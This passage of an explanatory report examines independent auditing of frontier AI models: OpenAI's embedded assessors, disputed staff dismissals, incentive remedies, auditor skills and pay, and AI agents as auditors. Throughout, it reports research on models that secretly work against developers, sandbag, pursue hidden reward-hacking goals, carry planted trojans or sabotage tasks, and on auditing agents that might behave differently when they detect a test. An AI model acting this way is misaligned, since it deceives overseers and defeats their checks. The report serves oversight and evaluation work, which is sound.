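METR was in talks to join the arrangement at its own expense. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR responds that it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives.

A developer can influence what an evaluator publishes even without paying it. METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for free, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed this arrangement and stated that the summary did not cover the model's alignment, so readers can judge how far to rely on it.

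### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. One of them is that the company should have time to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers often allow such a delay, because a published flaw helps attackers until someone repairs it. But the delay needs a time limit, or the company can use it to silence the auditor.

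On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI may withhold information and selects the staff available for interviews |
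| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | A narrower scope than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal tests of alignment | Six weeks on site; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to find and correct faults | "Deep access", which OpenAI has not defined; the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

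Depending on the task, the assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, which is far more than black-box access. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, the training data and interviews suggest level 2, but six weeks is closer to the usual length of a level 1 audit. Goodfire's job looks more like consulting than auditing. It will publish some findings, but an organisation that helps to improve a model is badly placed to judge it later.

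Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. In the bridge example, the engineer who knew about the wet steel could not speak up without the vendor knowing.

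OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI added that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can publish their findings once it has removed confidential information. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists protocols for dispute resolution, conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods.

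The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily. But he concluded in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI had not mentioned that pledge and had presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord. The accord is easier to meet because it lets the company decide how much access the auditor gets.

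### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

Embedded evaluators depend on staff being willing to talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI made some people doubt that its staff would be. Around the start of October, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation.

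Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. He added that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property.

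Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denied that it had dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear rules on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three fired researchers had described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations in their letter to its leadership, including continued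 work with outside researchers.

The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has published no details of the violations, and the three have an interest in their own version. METR declined to comment. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, and that person may also be a critic.

The dismissals could harm audits whichever side is right. Balesni reported that former colleagues were afraid to speak, and employees who do not know which conversations are allowed will probably avoid outside assessors altogether. Written rules on what staff may tell an auditor would protect both sides. Brundage and colleagues also recommend protected channels for employees to report problems, particularly where an auditor must consider that the company may be hiding something.

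### Pooled fees, random assignment and an oversight board

Most proposed remedies take one or more decisions away from the audited company. With pooled fees, developers pay into a common fund that pays the auditors. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who compares the present system to credit ratings, wants both companies and governments to contribute. A pool would stop a developer from cutting off an auditor's income. It would not give auditors access to any more files, and developers could still influence which auditors get work if they appointed the people who run the fund.

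Random assignment prevents a company from shopping for a lenient auditor. The US Senate voted in 2010 to have a public board assign credit rating agencies, but the final law only ordered a study, and regulators never introduced the system. Scholl thinks random assignment would destroy the competition meant to make IVOs improve their methods. A scheme could keep some competition by giving more assignments to auditors whose past work stood up to inspection, so that they compete to satisfy inspectors rather than developers. But the field has few qualified auditors, and a random draw might assign a specialist in cyber attacks to judge a model's advice on mental health.

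An oversight board would inspect the audits. Brundage and colleagues propose one modelled on the PCAOB, a non-profit that has government-approved standards and can revoke an auditor's accreditation. In the earlier example, leniency was profitable because q was only 1%. Suppose the board re-examines one audit in five each year and detects leniency half the time when it is present. A verifier with a single lenient audit then has a 10% chance of losing its $20 million licence. Its expected loss is $2 million, which exceeds the $1 million it gains from leniency.

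A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, provides evidence that such changes work together. Factories there used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories instead. A central pool paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the result doesn't show how much random assignment or pooled fees would achieve alone.

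The Gujarat inspectors could also measure the same chimney again. An AI oversight board could similarly repeat a test of error rates, but it would have no instrument reading to check a judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer. The board could examine whether the auditor had followed a sound method and seen enough evidence, though a careful audit might still reach the wrong answer.

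None of the three remedies gives an auditor access. To address this, Brundage and colleagues borrow a rule from financial auditing. If a company refuses to provide information without good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion and report the refusal. They would let the company correct factual errors in a draft and record its objections, but not decide the conclusions.

The road department can get much of this protection through its purchasing contract. It could choose and pay the audit firm itself, recovering the cost through a lower price for the classifier. The contract could give the firm access to the training photographs and the engineers, and let the department publish the report after the vendor has had 30 days to correct errors. If the vendor refuses these terms, the department can buy from someone else. Drivers who use the bridge have no such contract with the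 vendor, and neither do most people whom a leading AI model could harm.

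## Who has the skill and the means to audit

A contract can give an audit firm access to the bridge vendor's files, but the firm also needs people who can use them. Someone must understand machine learning well enough to run a gradient search or notice a badly designed test. The firm also needs a bridge engineer, because a hairline crack in a main beam matters more than a wide one in a kerb, and an investigator who will ask who labelled the photographs and pick records at random instead of accepting the vendor's selection. Few people have all these skills, so the auditor will usually be a team. The team also needs enough computing power to run its tests and enough time to follow up what it finds.

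Skilled evaluators also need enough time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed to examine GPT-6 Astra in five business days before its release. It narrowed its assessment and got only four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

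### What each kind of auditor has

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, and organisations of the same kind can differ a great deal.

| | Machine learning | Field of use | Investigation | Computing power | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Strong | Mixed | Know their own records best | Very large | Limited by release dates |
| Government institutes | Strong in Britain; the US office is small | Strong on security | Strong on security | Large in Britain | Often days or weeks before a release |
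| Non-profit evaluators | Strong | Narrow | Strong but small teams | Largely supplied by developers | Often days or weeks before a release |
| Accounting and consulting firms | A few specialist units | Broad | Strong on records and interviews | Can buy it | Can assign staff for years |
| Universities | Strong | Broadest | Varies | Limited | Long, but results come slowly |

Britain's AI Security Institute has the strongest combination of skill and means outside the developers. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that the institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute also has priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion. It is less clear how much its staff learn about how companies build their models. The New York Times reports that they receive no information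 about how the leading models are trained, while the institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if companies describe their methods in general terms but withhold the details an auditor would want to check.

METR has worked with far fewer people. For a risk report published in May 2026, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and one of its researchers spent weeks working inside Anthropic, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR depends on developers for much of its computing because they give it free access and tokens.

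A small auditor that holds several companies' secrets is also a target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In one, attackers stole a key for running public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An auditor therefore has to pay for security staff as well as researchers, which is harder for an organisation of 50 people than for a large accounting firm.

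An evaluator can get help from experts in the field it is testing. Vals AI tests models on the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors, and its chief executive explains that institutions in each field help it choose representative tasks (Krishnan, 2026, *Series A*). The bridge auditor could ask an engineering institute to choose the test photographs. This would give the auditor a better test, but someone would still have to judge whether the results support the vendor's claim.

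Universities have experts in almost every field, and some investigations need no computing power. The students who searched 391 employers' websites for New York's hiring audits mainly needed patience and a clear procedure. A statistician and a bridge engineer could also do most of the road department's audit. The shortage of skilled people matters most for the largest language models, where the auditor has to understand how the developer trained the model and how it might conceal something.

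### Why the experts work for developers

Funding for outside evaluators has grown quickly. CNBC reported METR's and Vals AI's growth in October 2026, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) says the research non-profit received these funding commitments in 2025. The developer salaries below come from Zero G Talent's *Research Scientist Compensation Across Frontier Tech*, which combines job adverts with a few user reports. The other salaries come from job adverts, including METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* and the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*.

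The number of safety staff at developers is also an estimate. When OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI would not give their own figures, Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* used a count by the research firm Glass.ai, based on LinkedIn profiles and other public sources. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the count was too low but offered no alternative.

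| Organisation | Staff | Money | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four large developers | 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 | – | Median base for research scientists about $295,000 at OpenAI and $300,000 at Anthropic |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year | £65,000–145,000, including an allowance |
| US CAISI | – | About $10 million a year | – |
| METR | Fewer than 50 full-time | About $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026; $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 | $250,000–450,000 base |
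| Vals AI | About 30, up from 8 at the start of 2026 | $40 million raised in August 2026 | – |

METR can match developers' salaries, but as a non-profit it cannot offer shares, which can be worth far more. The New York Times reports that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, a $100,000 stake from early 2023 would be worth $22.5 million, ignoring dilution from new investors. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, sold his Anthropic shares to avoid a conflict of interest, and many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages.

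Pay is only part of the explanation. A few companies hold the largest models and the computers that train them, so people learn how such models go wrong mainly by working there. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, spent three years at OpenAI, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and several leaders of the British institute came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes explains that METR has to hire people who might otherwise join a developer, because developers' arguments that their models are safe increasingly depend on fine details of training.

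An auditor with the right experience will often have former colleagues at the company being audited. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that this is probably unavoidable. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave very few people able to audit the largest models.

Higher public pay could help more than the gap in total earnings suggests. The British institute exceeds the usual civil service pay limits by adding a technical allowance to base pay. At the top level, the allowance makes up £70,395 of the £145,000 salary. Raising 100 people from that maximum, about $195,000, to the $300,000 base that Anthropic pays would cost $10.5 million a year, or about 12% of the institute's budget. The real cost would be higher because most staff earn less than the maximum, but it would still be small compared with what developers spend.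 The American office, CAISI, is in a much worse position because its whole budget would cover only 33 salaries of $300,000, with nothing left for computing.

An auditor can gain up-to-date knowledge without matching developers' pay through secondments, in which a developer lends it an employee for a fixed period. But the employee can hardly judge the company they will return to, and rival developers will not want to show them confidential files. Secondees are therefore more useful for building tests and teaching colleagues than for reaching verdicts. An outsider can gain similar knowledge by working inside a developer without becoming its employee, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic.

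A new doctoral student may need several years to become a capable researcher, and developers release new models every few months. Teaching people who already have one of the skills an audit requires is quicker. A financial auditor could learn which training records to request, and a bridge engineer could learn how many photographs a test needs. Neither could audit a frontier model alone, but they could take over work that now occupies scarce machine-learning researchers.

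### Checking the auditor's competence

Professional certificates are the most familiar check on an auditor's skill. In 2025, ISACA, an association of IT auditors, introduced the Advanced in AI Audit qualification for people who already hold an audit credential. Passing its exam can show that someone knows what to ask about an AI system's governance, risks and data, but not that they could find a trojan in the system.

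ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and certification bodies issue certificates to organisations that meet it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for those certification bodies, including the competence of their auditors. It adds AI-specific rules to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. A national accreditation body can check that a certification body meets the requirements in ISO/IEC 42006.

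All of this concerns the management system. The bridge vendor might earn a certificate for assigning responsibility for errors, recording complaints and reviewing its risks, even though its classifier misses cracks in wet steel. An auditor competent to issue that certificate may be unable to test the classifier. The road department should therefore ask what a certificate covers, even if an accredited firm issued it.

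AEF-1 calls for evaluators to report the conditions of their work and their conflicts of interest. Readers can learn from this that SecureBio had only four days, but not whether its biologists asked the right questions.

Tests on models with planted flaws measure an auditor's performance directly. Medical laboratories already take similar tests, in which an outside body sends them samples whose contents it knows and checks their answers. An examiner could give an auditor a mixture of clean and flawed models without saying how many are flawed. Without clean models in the mixture, an auditor could get a perfect score by reporting that every model is flawed.

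Such an exam needs many models, for the same reason that a short run of tests without a failure proves little. If an auditor catches all n flawed models in an independent sample, the lowest detection rate d compatible with that score, at 95% confidence, is:

d = 0.05^(1/n)

An auditor who catches ten out of ten flawed models has shown a detection rate of at least 74%, and so might still miss a quarter of such flaws in future. To show a rate of at least 95%, the auditor would have to catch 59 out of 59. The auditors in the British sandbagging game spent 240 hours on five models, or 48 hours each. At that pace, 59 flawed models would take one person about 2,800 hours, well over a year of work, not counting any time spent on clean models.

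A smaller exam would still expose an incompetent auditor. In the sandbagging game, for example, even specialists could be highly confident and wrong. But a good score shows only that an auditor can find flaws like those in the exam, and examiners can plant only flaws they have thought of. They would also have to replace the models regularly, because auditors could learn the old ones.

### Where the government-funded tools went

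The DARPA and IARPA programmes produced material that could help with training and exams, but little of it seems to have reached third-party auditors.

ART, the library of attacks behind Armory, has spread further than any other software from GARD. IBM created it and gave it to the Linux Foundation in 2020, and researchers use it widely. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office supported HEART, a version of ART for military testers, as part of a collection of test software called JATIC. The collection also includes saliency-map tools that began in XAI. Military testers check systems that their own department buys, so they are second-party auditors. No published third-party audit of a commercial model appears to rely on Armory itself.

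NIST's collections of trojaned models have mainly served researchers who build detectors, and even among them, TrojAI's managers wanted more outside participation than they got. The closest thing to an audit was TrojAI's own search for trojans in public model repositories. MAGNET has no obvious users outside AIQ, but this is weaker evidence of failure because AIQ is still running.

Some of the reasons are practical. DARPA and IARPA pay research teams to meet a programme's milestones, and nobody has to maintain the software after the funding ends. Many of the tools need model weights that developers will not hand over. Most of TrojAI's rounds and much of GARD concerned small classifiers, while people who evaluate the leading developers' systems now work on language models and agents.

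Evaluators have built software for their own work and shared it. The AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a set of tools for testing language models. METR released Hawk, which runs large numbers of evaluations in the cloud, and states in its progress report that at least one government unit uses it. Both organisations need these tools themselves, so they have a reason to maintain them.

The TrojAI collections could still be useful for testing auditors, because NIST knows which models it poisoned and how. Trainees could practise on the published models, and examiners could then test them on hidden ones, counting missed trojans and false alarms. The models are too small and old to show whether someone can audit a frontier model, but they would be a reasonable test for a firm that offers to check image classifiers.

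### AI systems as auditors

AI agents could relieve the shortage of people and time, since a developer or auditor can run hundreds of them at once. In July 2025, Anthropic described several agents that audit language models. One investigated the model that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained to pursue reward hacking secretly, and found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. A different agent searched broadly for odd behaviour and found seven out of ten behaviours the researchers had planted in test models.

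Combining investigations helps, but the auditor has to recognise the right answer. If ten independent attempts each have a 13% chance of success, at least one will succeed about 75% of the time, but most of the ten reports will still be wrong.

The agent that Sheshadri and colleagues built for AuditBench in 2026 succeeded in 58% of runs with its best tool. It was tested on different models from the previous year's agent and could make ten guesses per run, so its higher success rate does not show how much auditing agents improved in a year. Anthropic's test with sabotaging models suggests that people are still better at the final judgement, since a researcher identified all three saboteurs while the automated tool's report identified only one.

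An auditing model is itself a learned system that nobody fully understands, so it may have a hidden flaw. If it comes from the same developer as the model being audited, the two may also share training data and blind spots. METR and Redwood's investigators faced this problem at OpenAI, where the AI assistants that read the transcripts were based on a model that had taken part in the attack.

Even if no one can explain an auditing agent's reasoning, it can be tested on models with known flaws. The test measures how often the agent finds a flaw and how often it reports one in a model that has none. Testing an agent also costs much less than testing a person. Sheshadri and colleagues could run their agent 896 times with each tool, which no human team could do.

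Testing an auditing agent on planted flaws only partly answers the objection, because the test treats the agent as a black box. The agent might recognise the planted flaws as an exercise and behave differently in a real audit. It might also find planted flaws but miss those that develop gradually.

How much these doubts matter depends on what the agent reports. If it finds a prompt that makes a model sabotage a task, a person can check the finding by entering the same prompt, without having to trust the agent. A report that it found nothing is only as reliable as the agent's search.

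Suppose 20% of models have a serious flaw, and an auditing agent finds 58% of the flaws and never flags a clean model. If the agent finds nothing, the chance that the model is flawed falls to about 9.5%. If a second agent with the same detection rate also finds nothing, and its mistakes are independent of the first agent's, the chance falls to about 4%. If both agents miss the same flaws, the chance stays at 9.5%. An auditor who uses two agents should therefore choose agents built on models from different developers, test both on the same planted flaws, and count how often they miss the same ones.
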